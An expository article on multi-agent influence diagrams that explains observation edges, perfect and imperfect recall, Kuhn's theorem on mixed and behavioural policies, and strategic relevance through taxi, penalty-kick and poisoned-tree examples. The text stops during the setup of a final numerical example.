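# Memory, observation and types of strategy in multi-agent influence diagrams

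## How a game is drawn as a graph and what an observation edge says

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents a game as a graph. A game here is a situation in which several agents make choices, and what each agent gets may depend on the others' choices and on luck. The graph is directed and acyclic, which means that its nodes are connected by arrows and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, built MAIDs from two older tools. One was the Bayesian network, a graph of random variables in which the arrows into a variable come from the variables that its probabilities depend on. The other was the influence diagram, which adds a single decision maker's choices and payoffs to such a network. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence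 Diagrams*, list the study of deception and the design of safe and fair AI systems among the later uses of MAIDs.

Unlike other arrows, an arrow that ends at a choice shows something the agent knows when it chooses. It can represent a memory, a message, or an observation of another player's move. A missing arrow can represent ignorance, forgetting, or two players moving at the same time. These arrows affect what an agent can achieve and, in some games, whether a stable outcome exists.

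### The taxi and Alice

Fox and colleagues introduce MAIDs with a small game. An autonomous taxi decides whether to offer a passenger, Alice, a discount. The taxi knows whether it has made enough journeys to meet a quota. Alice sees the price and accepts or rejects the ride. The taxi maximises profit, but it pays a penalty if Alice rejects the ride before it has met its quota. The municipality uses this penalty to try to keep unnecessary taxis off the streets. Alice's payoff depends only on the price and her answer.

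The graph of this game has five nodes, of three types. A chance node stands for a variable whose value no agent chooses. The only one in this game is the quota Q, which is either "short" or "met". A decision node stands for an agent's choice. The taxi has T (discount or full price) and Alice has A (accept or reject). A utility node holds a payoff, and in this game each agent has one, U_T for the taxi and U_A for Alice. By convention, chance nodes are circles, decision nodes are squares and utility nodes are diamonds. In general, an agent may have several decision nodes and several utility nodes, and its payoff is the sum of its utility nodes. No edge leaves a utility node.

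There are two kinds of edge. An edge into a chance or utility node expresses dependence, as in a Bayesian network. U_T has edges from Q, T and A because the taxi's profit depends on all three, while U_A has edges only from T and A. An edge into a decision node, often drawn dotted, is an observation edge. It means that when the agent decides, it knows the value of the node where the edge starts. The taxi game has two observation edges, from Q to T and from T to A. There is no edge from Q to A because Alice does not observe the quota.

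A decision context is one combination of values of everything an agent observes at a decision. Alice has two, "discount" and "full price"; the taxi also has two, "short" and "met". A decision rule gives the probability of each available action in each decision context. *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013) points out, for the single-agent case, that a decision maker may let a choice depend on only some of its observations, or on none. An observation edge therefore sets an upper limit on what the choice can depend on.

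### Probabilities, payoffs and equilibrium

Once every decision has a rule, nothing in the graph is left open, and the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. The probability of any complete course of play is then a product with one factor for each node, each factor depending only on the nodes that point to it. For the taxi game it is

Pr(q, t, a, u_T, u_A) = Pr(q) · π_T(t | q) · π_A(a | t) · Pr(u_T | q, t, a) · Pr(u_A | t, a),

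where the lower-case letters are particular values and π_T and π_A are the two decision rules. The last two factors are always 0 or 1, since payoffs follow from their causes without further chance. The missing edge shows up in the third factor, which is π_A(a | t) and not π_A(a | t, q). Whatever rule Alice picks, her answer can respond to the quota only by way of the price.

An agent's expected utility is its average payoff under this distribution. For agent i, this is the sum of Pr(U = u) · u over all possible values u of each of its utility nodes U.

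Some numbers will help; they are invented for illustration and are not those of Fox and colleagues. Let the taxi be short of its quota with probability 0.4. A ride at full price earns the taxi 3, and a discounted ride loses it 1. If Alice rejects, the taxi loses 4 when it is short and nothing when it has met the quota. Alice gains 2 from a discounted ride, loses 1 on a ride at full price, and gets 0 if she stays at home. Suppose that the taxi offers a discount exactly when it is short. Alice has two contexts and two actions in each, hence 2 × 2 = 4 decision rules without randomness:

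| Alice's decision rule | On a discount | On full price | Alice's expected utility | Taxi's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | accept | accept | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Accept discounts only | accept | reject | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Accept full price only | reject | accept | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Always reject | reject | reject | 0 | −1.6 |

The first row, for example, gives Alice 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2. Her best rule is to accept discounts only. Given that rule, the taxi cannot gain by changing its own. When it is short of its quota, it loses 1 by offering a discount and would lose 4 by offering full price. When it has met the quota, it loses nothing by offering full price and would lose 1 by offering a discount. The two rules therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

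The game has a second, less convincing Nash equilibrium, in which Alice rejects every offer and the taxi always asks full price. The taxi has no reason to offer a discount, because Alice would refuse it. Alice's rule is bad in the context "discount", but a Nash equilibrium depends only on expected utility, and the rule doesn't lower hers because that context has probability zero. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat and have stricter definitions of equilibrium that exclude it.

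### What the missing edge costs

With the taxi's rule held fixed, Alice loses nothing by not seeing the quota. An edge from Q to A would raise the number of her decision contexts from two to four and the number of her non-random rules from four to sixteen. None of the sixteen would beat "accept discounts only", because her payoff does not depend on the quota once the price is settled. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines the value of information of a variable as the best expected utility with the observation edge minus the best without it, so the quota's value of information for Alice is zero.

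A missing observation edge can lower a player's payoff, as it does in a game from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). A worker, who is hard-working or lazy, chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not the worker's temperament. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working and that none goes to university, so the firm can't infer temperament from education. Hiring everybody then yields 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and hiring nobody yields −0.5. With an edge from temperament to the hiring decision, the firm would hire only the hard workers and average 1.5, which is 1 more than it can get without the edge.

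An agent that does not observe a variable may still learn something about it. If Alice knows the taxi's rule, she can infer for certain from a discount that the taxi is short of its quota. If the taxi also gave discounts a third of the time after meeting the quota, the probability that it was short, given a discount, would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3. This inference depends on the other player's decision rule and can change with it, whereas an agent with an observation edge from the variable sees the variable's value whatever the others do.

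### Pure, behavioural and mixed policies

A policy covers all of one agent's decisions. There are three types, which differ in whether and when the agent randomises. A pure policy has one deterministic decision rule for each decision. A behavioural policy also has one decision rule for each decision, but the rules may be random, and the agent randomises independently at each decision. A mixed policy is a probability distribution over pure policies. The agent draws one pure policy before play begins and follows it throughout.

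Mixed and behavioural policies are equivalent for Alice because she decides only once. She could toss a coin between "always accept" and "always reject", or between "accept discounts only" and "accept full price only". Either way she accepts a discount half the time and full price half the time, and since she sees only one price per play, nobody could tell the two mixtures apart. A behavioural policy that accepts with probability one half at each price has the same effect. It needs two parameters, one for each price, while a mixed policy needs three, because its four probabilities must sum to one. Fox and colleagues note that a mixed policy can need exponentially more parameters than a behavioural one.

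Behavioural and mixed policies can differ when an agent makes two decisions. Suppose the taxi sets a price for Alice and later one for Bob. Under a behavioural policy, it might toss a separate coin for each passenger, and half the time only one of them would get a discount. Under a mixed policy, it might toss a single coin in the morning to choose between "discount for both" and "discount for neither", and the two prices would always match. The taxi could get the same result by deciding afresh each time only if it knows what it charged Alice when it quotes Bob a price.

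### The same game as a tree

Game theorists more often draw a game as a tree, called the extensive form, and they proved many results about memory for trees before anyone extended them to MAIDs. Each node of the tree is a point that play can reach by exactly one history, and each branch is an action or a move of nature. The taxi game splits on the quota, then on the price, then on Alice's answer, which gives eight endpoints and four nodes at which Alice moves. She cannot tell "short, discount" from "met, discount", so these two nodes form an information set, which is a group of nodes that a player cannot distinguish and at which it must therefore use the same action probabilities. Her two full-price nodes form another. Koller and Milch show how to turn any MAID into a tree. Their method places two nodes for the same decision in one information set if and only if everything observed at that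 decision has the same values at both. Information sets then correspond one to one with pairs of a decision and a decision context, and every set of behavioural policies yields the same payoffs in the tree as in the MAID. The tree can be far larger than the MAID. In their example of landowners who build in turn along a new road, the MAID grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the tree grows exponentially.

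### Never known, or known and lost

An edge can be missing because an agent never knew something, as Alice never knew the quota, or because the agent has lost information it once had. Suppose the taxi may make a second offer after Alice has answered, and call this decision R. At R the taxi observes the first price and Alice's answer but no longer has its journey count, so the graph has edges from T and A to R but none from Q to R. On its own, the missing edge from Q to R looks just like the missing edge from Q to A, although the taxi did observe Q at its earlier decision T.

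The gap between Q and A is a case of imperfect information, in which an agent does not know something that another agent knew or did. The gap between Q and R is a case of imperfect recall, in which an agent has forgotten its own earlier choice or something it observed when making it. The distinction depends on which agent makes each decision. If the company handed R to a second piece of software with the same interest in profit, the arrows would stay the same, but the missing edge would become a case of imperfect information.

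Fox and colleagues use formal definitions that go back to Koller and Milch. An agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. A game has perfect information if the decisions of all agents can be put in a single order so that, at each one, the agent observes all earlier decisions and everything that was observed when they were made. Perfect information implies perfect recall for every agent, but not the reverse. In the original taxi game, both agents have perfect recall because each decides only once. The game lacks perfect information because the taxi observes the quota and Alice, who moves later, does not. Under this definition, a game can have perfect information even if it contains a chance variable that no agent ever observes.

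### The edges that older diagrams left out

Much of the older literature on influence diagrams interprets a missing edge differently because it assumes "no forgetting". Under this assumption, the decision maker remembers at each decision everything it knew at earlier decisions and what it chose. Some papers treat this as part of being rational. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) says that a valid diagram for a rational individual must have at least one order of decisions in which all earlier observations and decisions are known before any later decision. Memory edges then add no information, so authors could leave them out and readers would have to add them mentally. In the taxi game with a second offer, the edge from Q to R would count as present even if it were not drawn.

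Limited-memory influence diagrams dropped the assumption of perfect recall. Van Merwijk and colleagues explain that in these diagrams the presence or absence of an edge determines whether a decision can depend on an earlier observation or choice, just as it does for any other variable. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013) gives the example of a pig breeder. Each month a vet tests a pig for a disease, and the breeder decides whether to treat it. The test is sometimes wrong. The breeder keeps no records on individual pigs, so at each decision he knows only the latest result. Each of the diagram's three treatment decisions therefore has a single observation edge, which comes from that month's test.

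Under the no-forgetting convention, the same graph would describe a breeder who remembers every earlier test result and treatment decision for each pig. Nilsson and Lauritzen make this memory explicit by adding edges to each decision from all earlier decisions and from everything observed at them. The second decision gains two edges and the third gains four. If each test is either positive or negative and the breeder either treats or does not, the number of decision contexts at the third decision rises from 2 to 32. Over all three decisions, the number of pure policies rises from 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 without records to 2^42, about 4.4 trillion, with them.

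The older convention also assumed regularity, or the single-decision-maker condition, which Khaled (2013) separates from no forgetting in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*. If regularity is relaxed, a diagram can describe cooperating agents, some of whom don't know what others have decided. Relaxing the no-forgetting assumption lets a decision depend on a limited number of past observations, which may make the policy worse but easier to find.

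MAIDs follow the explicit convention. In Koller and Milch's definition, a decision can depend only on the variables that point to it. This applies even to the agent's own past, so an agent needs an edge for every item it remembers. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) later showed how many decision contexts this can create. In its version of the road example, each landowner sees every plot built on before his own, and there are three types of building and three types of land. An owner in the third row then has 3^5 = 243 decision contexts, and each further row multiplies the number by nine. The paper shows that the edges between non-adjacent rows can be deleted, leaving at most 27 contexts per decision, and that every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original.

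Leaving out memory edges can also make a problem harder to solve. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that when all memory edges are present, a single decision maker can find an optimal policy one decision at a time, starting from the last. They say that finding an optimal policy for limited-memory diagrams in general is prohibitively complex, because the best rule at one decision may depend on the rule the same agent follows at another.

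## A player who remembers everything, and Kuhn's theorem

An agent that remembers its whole past is the easiest kind to analyse, partly because it can do as well by randomising at each decision as by randomising once before play. Harold Kuhn proved this for game trees in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953), and the result also holds for MAIDs.

### Perfect recall

Perfect recall requires each of an agent's decisions to observe everything that the agent chose and observed earlier. If D_1, D_2, ..., D_m are the decisions in order and Pa(D) is the set of nodes with an edge into D, the condition is

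Pa(D_j) ∪ {D_j} ⊆ Pa(D_k) whenever j < k.

Suppose a striker takes two penalties. Before the first, he sees which way the wind blows (W). He then chooses left or right for the first shot (S_1) and again for the second (S_2). The edge from W to S_1 represents what he sees. Perfect recall requires two more edges, one from S_1 to S_2 because he remembers where he shot, and one from W to S_2 because he remembers the wind. He doesn't need to know which way the goalkeeper dived, because perfect recall covers only the agent's own choices and observations.

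Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, treat these two requirements separately, as memory of past actions and memory of past information. An agent can have one without the other. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) describes a player as acting through a series of representatives, one for each decision. The player has perfect recall if every representative knows at least what the earlier ones knew and did.

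In a game tree, perfect recall is a condition on information sets. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, attach to each node a record of the information sets the player passed through on the way there, in order, and what she did at each. She has perfect recall if and only if nodes in the same information set always have the same record. A player who remembered her record could tell apart two nodes with different records, so they would not belong in the same information set.

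### What the theorem claims

Two policies of an agent are equivalent if they lead to the same probability distribution over outcomes, whatever policies the other agents follow. An outcome here is a full course of play, specified by a value for every node in the graph. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states explicitly that the other agents may use mixed or behavioural policies, in any combination. If an agent swaps a policy for an equivalent one, no agent's expected utility changes.

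Kuhn's theorem has two halves, and they hold under different conditions:

- Every behavioural policy has an equivalent mixed policy, unless the agent is absent-minded, which means that it cannot tell whether it has already made a decision.
- Every mixed policy has an equivalent behavioural policy if the agent has perfect recall.

An agent that has merely forgotten an earlier observation or choice can therefore still turn any behavioural policy into a mixed one, but it may be unable to turn a mixed policy into a behavioural one. Perfect recall is enough for both conversions because it rules out absent-mindedness. Fox and colleagues explain that, in a MAID with perfect recall, an agent always observes strictly more at a later decision than at an earlier one, so the two decisions have different sets of contexts and cannot share a decision rule.

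Textbooks often give only the half of Kuhn's theorem about mixed policies. Kuhn had less need of a condition for the other half because his definition of a game excluded absent-minded players. As Heymann and colleagues point out, it did not allow two nodes on the same path to lie in one information set.

### Turning a mixed policy into a behavioural one

To find a behavioural policy that is equivalent to a given mixed one, one needs the probability of each action in each decision context. With perfect recall, a context c contains a full record of what the agent has chosen so far and what it knew each time. A pure policy fits c if it would have made those same choices, given those same observations. The decision rule is then

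π(d | c) = (weight of the pure policies that fit c and choose d there) / (weight of all the pure policies that fit c).

This is the ordinary conditional probability that someone who knew the weights and had seen the agent reach c would use to predict its next action. The other agents' policies may affect whether play reaches c, but they do not appear in the formula. The agent draws its pure policy independently of chance and of the other players, so their contribution to the probability of reaching c is the same for every pure policy consistent with c and cancels in the division.

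In a numerical example without the wind, L or R is the striker's first shot and l or r is his second. The pair (L, l) is the pure policy of shooting left both times, and the other pairs work the same way. The striker's mixed policy puts weight 0.5 on (L, l), 0.3 on (L, r) and 0.2 on (R, l).

At the first shot he has no past choices, so all three pure policies fit. Two of them begin with L, so P(L) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If he shot left, only (L, l) and (L, r) still fit, with a combined weight of 0.8. Since (L, l) has weight 0.5, P(l given L) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If he shot right, only (R, l) fits, so P(l given R) = 0.2/0.2 = 1.

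The striker can now ignore the original draw and randomise separately at each shot. He shoots left twice with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, left and then right with probability 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, and right and then left with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These are the weights he started with, so a goalkeeper who faced him many times could not tell which method he used.

The general proof rests on a cancellation that is already visible here. In 0.8 × (0.5/0.8), the 0.8 appears first as the weight of the policies that choose L and then as the weight of those that fit L. With three decisions and choices d_1, d_2 and d_3, let w(d_1), w(d_1, d_2) and w(d_1, d_2, d_3) be the weights of the pure policies that fit one, two and three of these choices. The behavioural policy gives the whole sequence the probability

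w(d_1) × w(d_1, d_2)/w(d_1) × w(d_1, d_2, d_3)/w(d_1, d_2) = w(d_1, d_2, d_3).

Each numerator cancels against the next denominator, leaving the probability of the sequence under the mixed policy. Hammond and colleagues use this argument to prove the result for MAIDs with any number of decisions and with observations between them. Heymann and colleagues extend the theorem to games in which a player chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as any offer between 0 and 1.

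### Why the memory edges are needed

Now delete the edge from S_1 to S_2. The striker no longer knows where he shot first, so his second decision has a single context and its rule can contain only one probability of l. Under the mixed policy he shoots left the second time with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If he keeps this figure and P(L) = 0.8 but randomises independently, he shoots left twice with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 instead of 0.5. The other probabilities change as well:

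| Course of play | Mixed policy | Behavioural policy with the edge | Independent rules without the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| left, right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| right, left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| right, right | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

No other choice of independent rules would fix this. To avoid "right, right", the striker would have to never shoot right at one of the two penalties, but under the mixed policy the striker sometimes shoots right at the first and sometimes at the second.

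The formula fails here because it uses the weight of the pure policies that fit the agent's past choices, and the striker's only context at S_2 now covers two different pasts. The formula gives 0.625 after L and 1 after R, but the decision rule needs a single value for that context. Foo and Schipper identify the property that perfect recall provides. If two nodes lie in the same information set, exactly the same pure policies of the player allow play to reach them. The ratio is then the same at both nodes, so the decision rule is well defined.

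Remembering one's actions is not enough. Suppose the wind again blows left or right with equal probability, and the graph has the edge from S_1 to S_2 but not the one from W to S_2. The striker tosses a coin to choose between two plans: shoot with the wind and then left, or shoot against the wind and then right. If he remembers at the second penalty that he first shot left, he must be following the first plan if the wind blew left and the second if it blew right. Without the edge from W he cannot tell which, so he cannot shoot left in the first case and right in the second, as the mixed policy requires. With the edge, only one plan fits what he knows, and the formula gives his second shot.

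Kuhn also proved a converse. If every decision offers at least two actions and every mixed policy of a player has an equivalent behavioural one, the player has perfect recall. Foo and Schipper's proof starts from two histories that the player cannot tell apart, although her earlier experience differed between them. It mixes two pure policies, one leading to each history, that choose different actions afterwards. An equivalent behavioural policy would have to give some action probability zero after one history and positive probability after the other, which is impossible because both histories are in the same information set.

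The converse concerns what the player can tell apart, which in a MAID may differ slightly from what the edges show. For example, suppose a camera films the first shot and the striker watches the recording before the second. The graph has edges from S_1 to the recording and from the recording to S_2, but none from S_1 to S_2, so the striker lacks perfect recall by the definition above. Yet if the camera never errs, he knows where he shot, and every mixed policy still has an equivalent behavioural one.

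### Contexts that the agent never reaches

The formula divides by the total weight of the pure policies that fit the context, so it gives 0/0 when none of them has positive weight. Suppose the striker's mixed policy puts weight 0.625 on (L, l) and 0.375 on (L, r). He then never shoots right first, so the formula doesn't define the probabilities for his second shot after R. Any rule can be used to set them. Hammond and colleagues make all actions equally likely, and Foo and Schipper mention the same choice as an example.

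This filler has no effect on outcomes because the agent's own earlier rule gives the path to that context probability zero, whatever policies the other players use. When the agent's policy allows a context but the others' current policies avoid it, some pure policies with positive weight fit that context, so the formula does determine the rule there. The formula must do so because equivalence has to hold against every policy of the others.

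The filler cannot change anyone's expected utility, so a Nash equilibrium remains one whatever filler is used. The filler can matter for stricter kinds of equilibrium that exclude non-credible threats, because these also require sensible choices in contexts that play does not reach. An agent that wants such an equilibrium must choose the missing rules carefully.

### Turning a behavioural policy into a mixed one

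In the opposite direction, the agent can turn a behavioural policy into a mixed policy by making all its random choices in advance. For every decision and every context, it draws an action with the probability that the behavioural policy assigns. The resulting list of actions is a pure policy, and its probability in the mixed policy is the product of the probabilities of all the actions drawn, including those for contexts that will not arise.

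With the memory edge in place, the striker's list has three entries: the first shot, the second shot after L, and the second shot after R. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such lists. The behavioural policy found above has P(L) = 0.8, P(l given L) = 0.625 and P(l given R) = 1, and gives positive weight to four of them:

| First shot | Second shot after L | Second shot after R | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | l | l | 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 = 0.5 |
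| L | r | l | 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 = 0.3 |
| R | l | l | 0.2 × 0.625 × 1 = 0.125 |
| R | r | l | 0.2 × 0.375 × 1 = 0.075 |

The original mixed policy used three pure policies and this one uses four, so converting to a behavioural policy and back does not recover the original. The two mixed policies are still equivalent. The last two lists differ only in what the striker would do after shooting left, which neither list does, and together they give "right, left" its probability of 0.2. Many mixed policies can therefore correspond to one behavioural policy. In this game a mixed policy has seven free parameters and a behavioural policy has three.

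The advance draw works without any memory of past choices, as long as the agent uses each entry on the list at most once per play. An absent-minded agent may use the same entry twice and must then repeat its action, whereas under a behavioural policy it would draw again.

An agent that is not absent-minded therefore never needs to randomise to do well against fixed opponents. Its behavioural policy has the same expected utility as an equivalent mixed policy, and that utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of pure policies, so at least one pure policy does at least as well. Randomising can still be necessary in equilibrium, because a goalkeeper who can predict every shot will adapt.

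### From the theorem to an equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues use both halves of the theorem to show that every MAID with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. John Nash had proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies. Replacing each agent's mixed policy in such an equilibrium with an equivalent behavioural one leaves all expected utilities unchanged. If some agent could then gain by switching to another behavioural policy, it could also have gained by switching to an equivalent mixed policy when the others played their original mixed policies. This contradicts the assumption that those policies were an equilibrium.

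The argument needs perfect recall only to get from mixed to behavioural policies. A weaker condition, sufficient recall, also guarantees that a behavioural equilibrium exists, but not that the two types of policy are equivalent. If an agent lacks even sufficient recall, a behavioural equilibrium may not exist.

### A memory that is complete but false

An observation edge in a MAID always gives the player the true value of the observed variable. Foo and Schipper study games in which a player can receive a false value because they are unaware of some of the available moves. Players in these games may remember everything they experienced and still be wrong about how they reached their current position.

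In one of their examples, player 2 does not know that player 1 has a third action. Player 2 believes he can reach his second decision only by choosing b over a at his first. When player 1 takes the unknown action, play moves straight to player 2's second decision. Player 2 has not acted yet, but the only explanation he can find is that he chose b.

Suppose he mixes equally between the plans "a at the first decision, a′ at the second" and "b at the first, b′ at the second". After the unknown action, this mixed policy produces a′ half the time. A behavioural policy that matches it in the game he has in mind must always choose b′ at the second decision, because in that game he reaches the second decision only with the plan that begins with b. This policy never produces a′, so the equivalence fails. Perfect recall, as Foo and Schipper formally define it, prevents forgetting but still allows false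 memories, so they recover the theorem by adding a condition that rules out such delusions.

### What a full memory costs

Perfect recall makes behavioural policies as powerful as mixed ones, but it greatly enlarges the behavioural policies themselves. Consider an agent that plays a game over several rounds. In each round it makes one observation with two possible values and then chooses between two actions. At round k it knows k observations, including the current one, and its k − 1 earlier actions. These are 2k − 1 binary facts, so the decision has 2^(2k−1) contexts:

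| Round | Edges into the decision | Decision contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 5 | 9 | 512 |
| 10 | 19 | 524,288 |

The graph stays readable, with 100 observation edges over ten rounds, but the number of contexts quadruples each round. A behavioural policy for all ten rounds needs one probability per context, or 699,050 in total. An agent that saw only the current observation would need 20. In a million complete plays, an agent with full memory learning by trial and error would meet each tenth-round context fewer than two times on average.

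Using a mixed policy does not avoid this problem. A general mixed policy needs a weight for each pure policy, and the ten-round game has 2^699,050 pure policies, a number with more than 210,000 digits.

An agent that follows a known pure policy can work out its past actions from its past observations, so it needs to remember only the observations. At round 10 that leaves 2^10 = 1,024 contexts. Edges from past actions matter when the agent randomises, because it can no longer work out its past actions from its observations alone. The conversion from mixed to behavioural policies also uses these edges in this case.

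Even the count of 1,024 contexts grows exponentially, doubling with every further round. Fox and colleagues note that work on the complexity of such graphs usually assumes that few edges enter any one node, which keeps the probability tables manageable. Perfect recall violates this assumption in any long game, because at each new decision the player must observe everything they observed at the previous one, and more.

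## Which decisions depend on which in the poisoned tree game

To find the best rule for one decision, an agent may first need to know the rules at other decisions, including others of its own. The game's graph shows which rules these might be before anyone specifies any probabilities or payoffs. Koller and Milch introduce the method with the Tree Killer example, a quarrel between neighbours.

### Alice, Bob and the tree

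Alice is thinking of building a patio behind her house. It would be worth more to her with a view of the ocean, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks the view. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he sees whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, whose treatment makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice must decide whether to build the patio before winter. By then she knows whether the doctor came, but she cannot observe the tree's health directly.

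The three decisions, in order of time, are Poison (Alice), Doctor (Bob) and Patio (Alice). There are two chance nodes, Sick and Dead, and three observation edges:

- Sick → Doctor, because Bob looks at the tree before deciding whether to call.
- Doctor → Patio, because Alice sees whether the doctor came.
- Poison → Patio, because Alice remembers what she did.

No arrows point to Poison because Alice knows nothing relevant when she makes that choice. Bob decides only once and Alice remembers her only earlier decision, so both have perfect recall. The game lacks perfect information because Bob does not see whether Alice poisoned the tree.

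The remaining edges represent dependence. Poison affects Sick, and both Sick and Doctor affect Dead. Alice has two utility nodes. View depends on Dead and Patio, and Effort, the trouble of poisoning, depends on Poison. Bob also has two utility nodes. Shade, the value of a living tree to him, depends on Dead, and Fee depends on Doctor.

### When one rule matters to another

Suppose that every decision rule is fixed except the one at a decision D. In each decision context c, the agent wants the action d that maximises

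Σ u · Pr(u | d, c),

where the sum runs over the possible values u of the agent's utility nodes downstream of D. Its other utility nodes drop out because D cannot influence them. The rule at another decision D′ can matter to this choice only if it can change one of these conditional probabilities.

Koller and Milch say that D "strategically relies" on D′, or that D′ is strategically relevant to D, if changing the rule at D′ alone can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal. Checking this directly would mean trying every possible set of rules and payoffs. Their graphical test instead uses d-separation, a standard way to tell from a graph alone whether one variable can carry information about another.

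### Three patterns on a path

A path, for this purpose, is a sequence of different nodes in which an arrow links each node to the next, whichever way the arrow points. Information can travel along a path that is open but not along one that is blocked. Which it is depends on what is already known about the nodes in between, and there are three patterns:

- In a chain, X → W → Z, knowing W blocks the path. Poison → Sick → Dead is a chain. Poisoning makes the tree more likely to die, but for someone who already knows that the tree is sick, the news that Alice poisoned it adds nothing to the forecast.
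- In a fork, X ← W → Z, knowing W also blocks the path. Doctor ← Sick → Dead is a fork. A doctor's visit suggests that the tree is sick, and a sick tree may die. Anyone who has seen the tree learns nothing further from the visit along this path, although the treatment itself still affects the tree through the direct arrow from Doctor to Dead.
- In a collider, X → W ← Z, the path is blocked until W, or something downstream of W, is known. Suppose that frost could also make the tree sick. Poison and frost have nothing to do with each other, but once the tree is known to be sick, learning that there was no frost makes poison more likely.

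Two nodes are d-separated, given a set of known nodes, if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent given the known nodes, whatever the probabilities in the model. If any path is open, the two nodes are d-connected, and some choice of probabilities makes them dependent.

### The test, pair by pair

To apply d-separation to decision rules, we treat the rule at D′ as a variable by adding a decision-rule node, Π_D′, with an arrow to D′. Koller and Milch call D′ s-reachable from D if Π_D′ is d-connected to at least one of the agent's utility nodes downstream of D, given D and everything observed at D. The probabilities above are conditioned on these same nodes.

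The tree game has three decisions and therefore six ordered pairs:

| Rule to optimise | Other rule | Known nodes | Path from the other rule's node | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Poison | Doctor, Sick | Π_Poison → Poison → Sick → Dead → Shade, blocked at Sick | no |
| Doctor | Patio | Doctor, Sick | Π_Patio → Patio → View ← Dead → Shade, blocked at View | no |
| Patio | Doctor | Patio, Doctor, Poison | Π_Doctor → Doctor ← Sick → Dead → View, open | yes |
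| Patio | Poison | Patio, Doctor, Poison | Π_Poison → Poison → Sick → Dead → View, blocked at Poison | no |
| Poison | Doctor | Poison | Π_Doctor → Doctor → Dead → View, open | yes |
| Poison | Patio | Poison | Π_Patio → Patio → View, open | yes |

The answer is "yes" unless every path is blocked. In the first row, for instance, all the paths from Alice's poisoning rule to Bob's payoff that go through the patio are blocked, because each has a collider at Patio or View, and Bob knows neither when he decides.

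The results agree with Koller and Milch's. Bob's rule doesn't depend on any other rule, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and how it became sick doesn't affect its chances of survival. Alice's poisoning rule depends on both other rules, because poisoning benefits her only if the tree is then likely to die and she makes use of the view.

Alice's rule for building the patio depends on Bob's rule for calling the tree doctor, even though she sees whether he called one. The doctor's visit is evidence about the tree's health, which is hidden from her, and the strength of that evidence depends on Bob's rule, as with the taxi's discount in the first section. If Bob called a doctor every autumn, Alice would learn nothing about the tree's health from a visit. In the graph, Doctor is a collider between Bob's rule and the tree's health, and Alice's observation of it opens the path between them.

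A player who sees another's action may still need to know the rule behind it. Koller and Milch give the example of a card game in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs the first player's rule to infer anything about the card from the bet. Seeing the action is enough when the second player's payoff depends on nothing hidden, as in a game with perfect information. When two players move simultaneously, the dependence between their rules runs in only one direction if one player's payoff is unaffected by the other's move.

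The relevance graph shows these results, with one node for each decision rule and an arrow from each relevant rule to the rule that relies on it. For the tree game, it has three arrows: Doctor → Patio, Doctor → Poison and Patio → Poison. A standard algorithm finds all the rules relevant to one decision in time proportional to the size of the game's graph, so even large relevance graphs are quick to draw.

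Papers differ on which way the arrows point. Koller and Milch (2001) draw them from a decision to the decisions it relies on, but reverse them in the 2003 journal version. Hammond, Fox and colleagues use the 2001 direction in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). Hammond and colleagues (2023) use the 2003 direction, as does *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The choice does not affect whether the graph has a cycle, but a reader who mistakes the direction will solve the game in the wrong order.

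### Solving the game in the right order

The arrows give the order Doctor, Patio, Poison, but the decisions are made in the order Poison, Doctor, Patio. Working backwards from the patio, the last move, would not help either, because Alice cannot choose her patio rule until she knows how to interpret a doctor's visit.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the steps. A poisoned tree becomes sick with probability 0.8 and an unpoisoned one with probability 0.2. A healthy tree always survives the winter. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9 if nobody treats it and 0.4 if the doctor comes. A living tree is worth 10 to Bob, and the doctor costs him 3. Alice gains 6 by building if the tree dies, loses 2 by building if it lives, and gets 0 if she does not build. Poisoning the tree reduces her payoff by 0.5.

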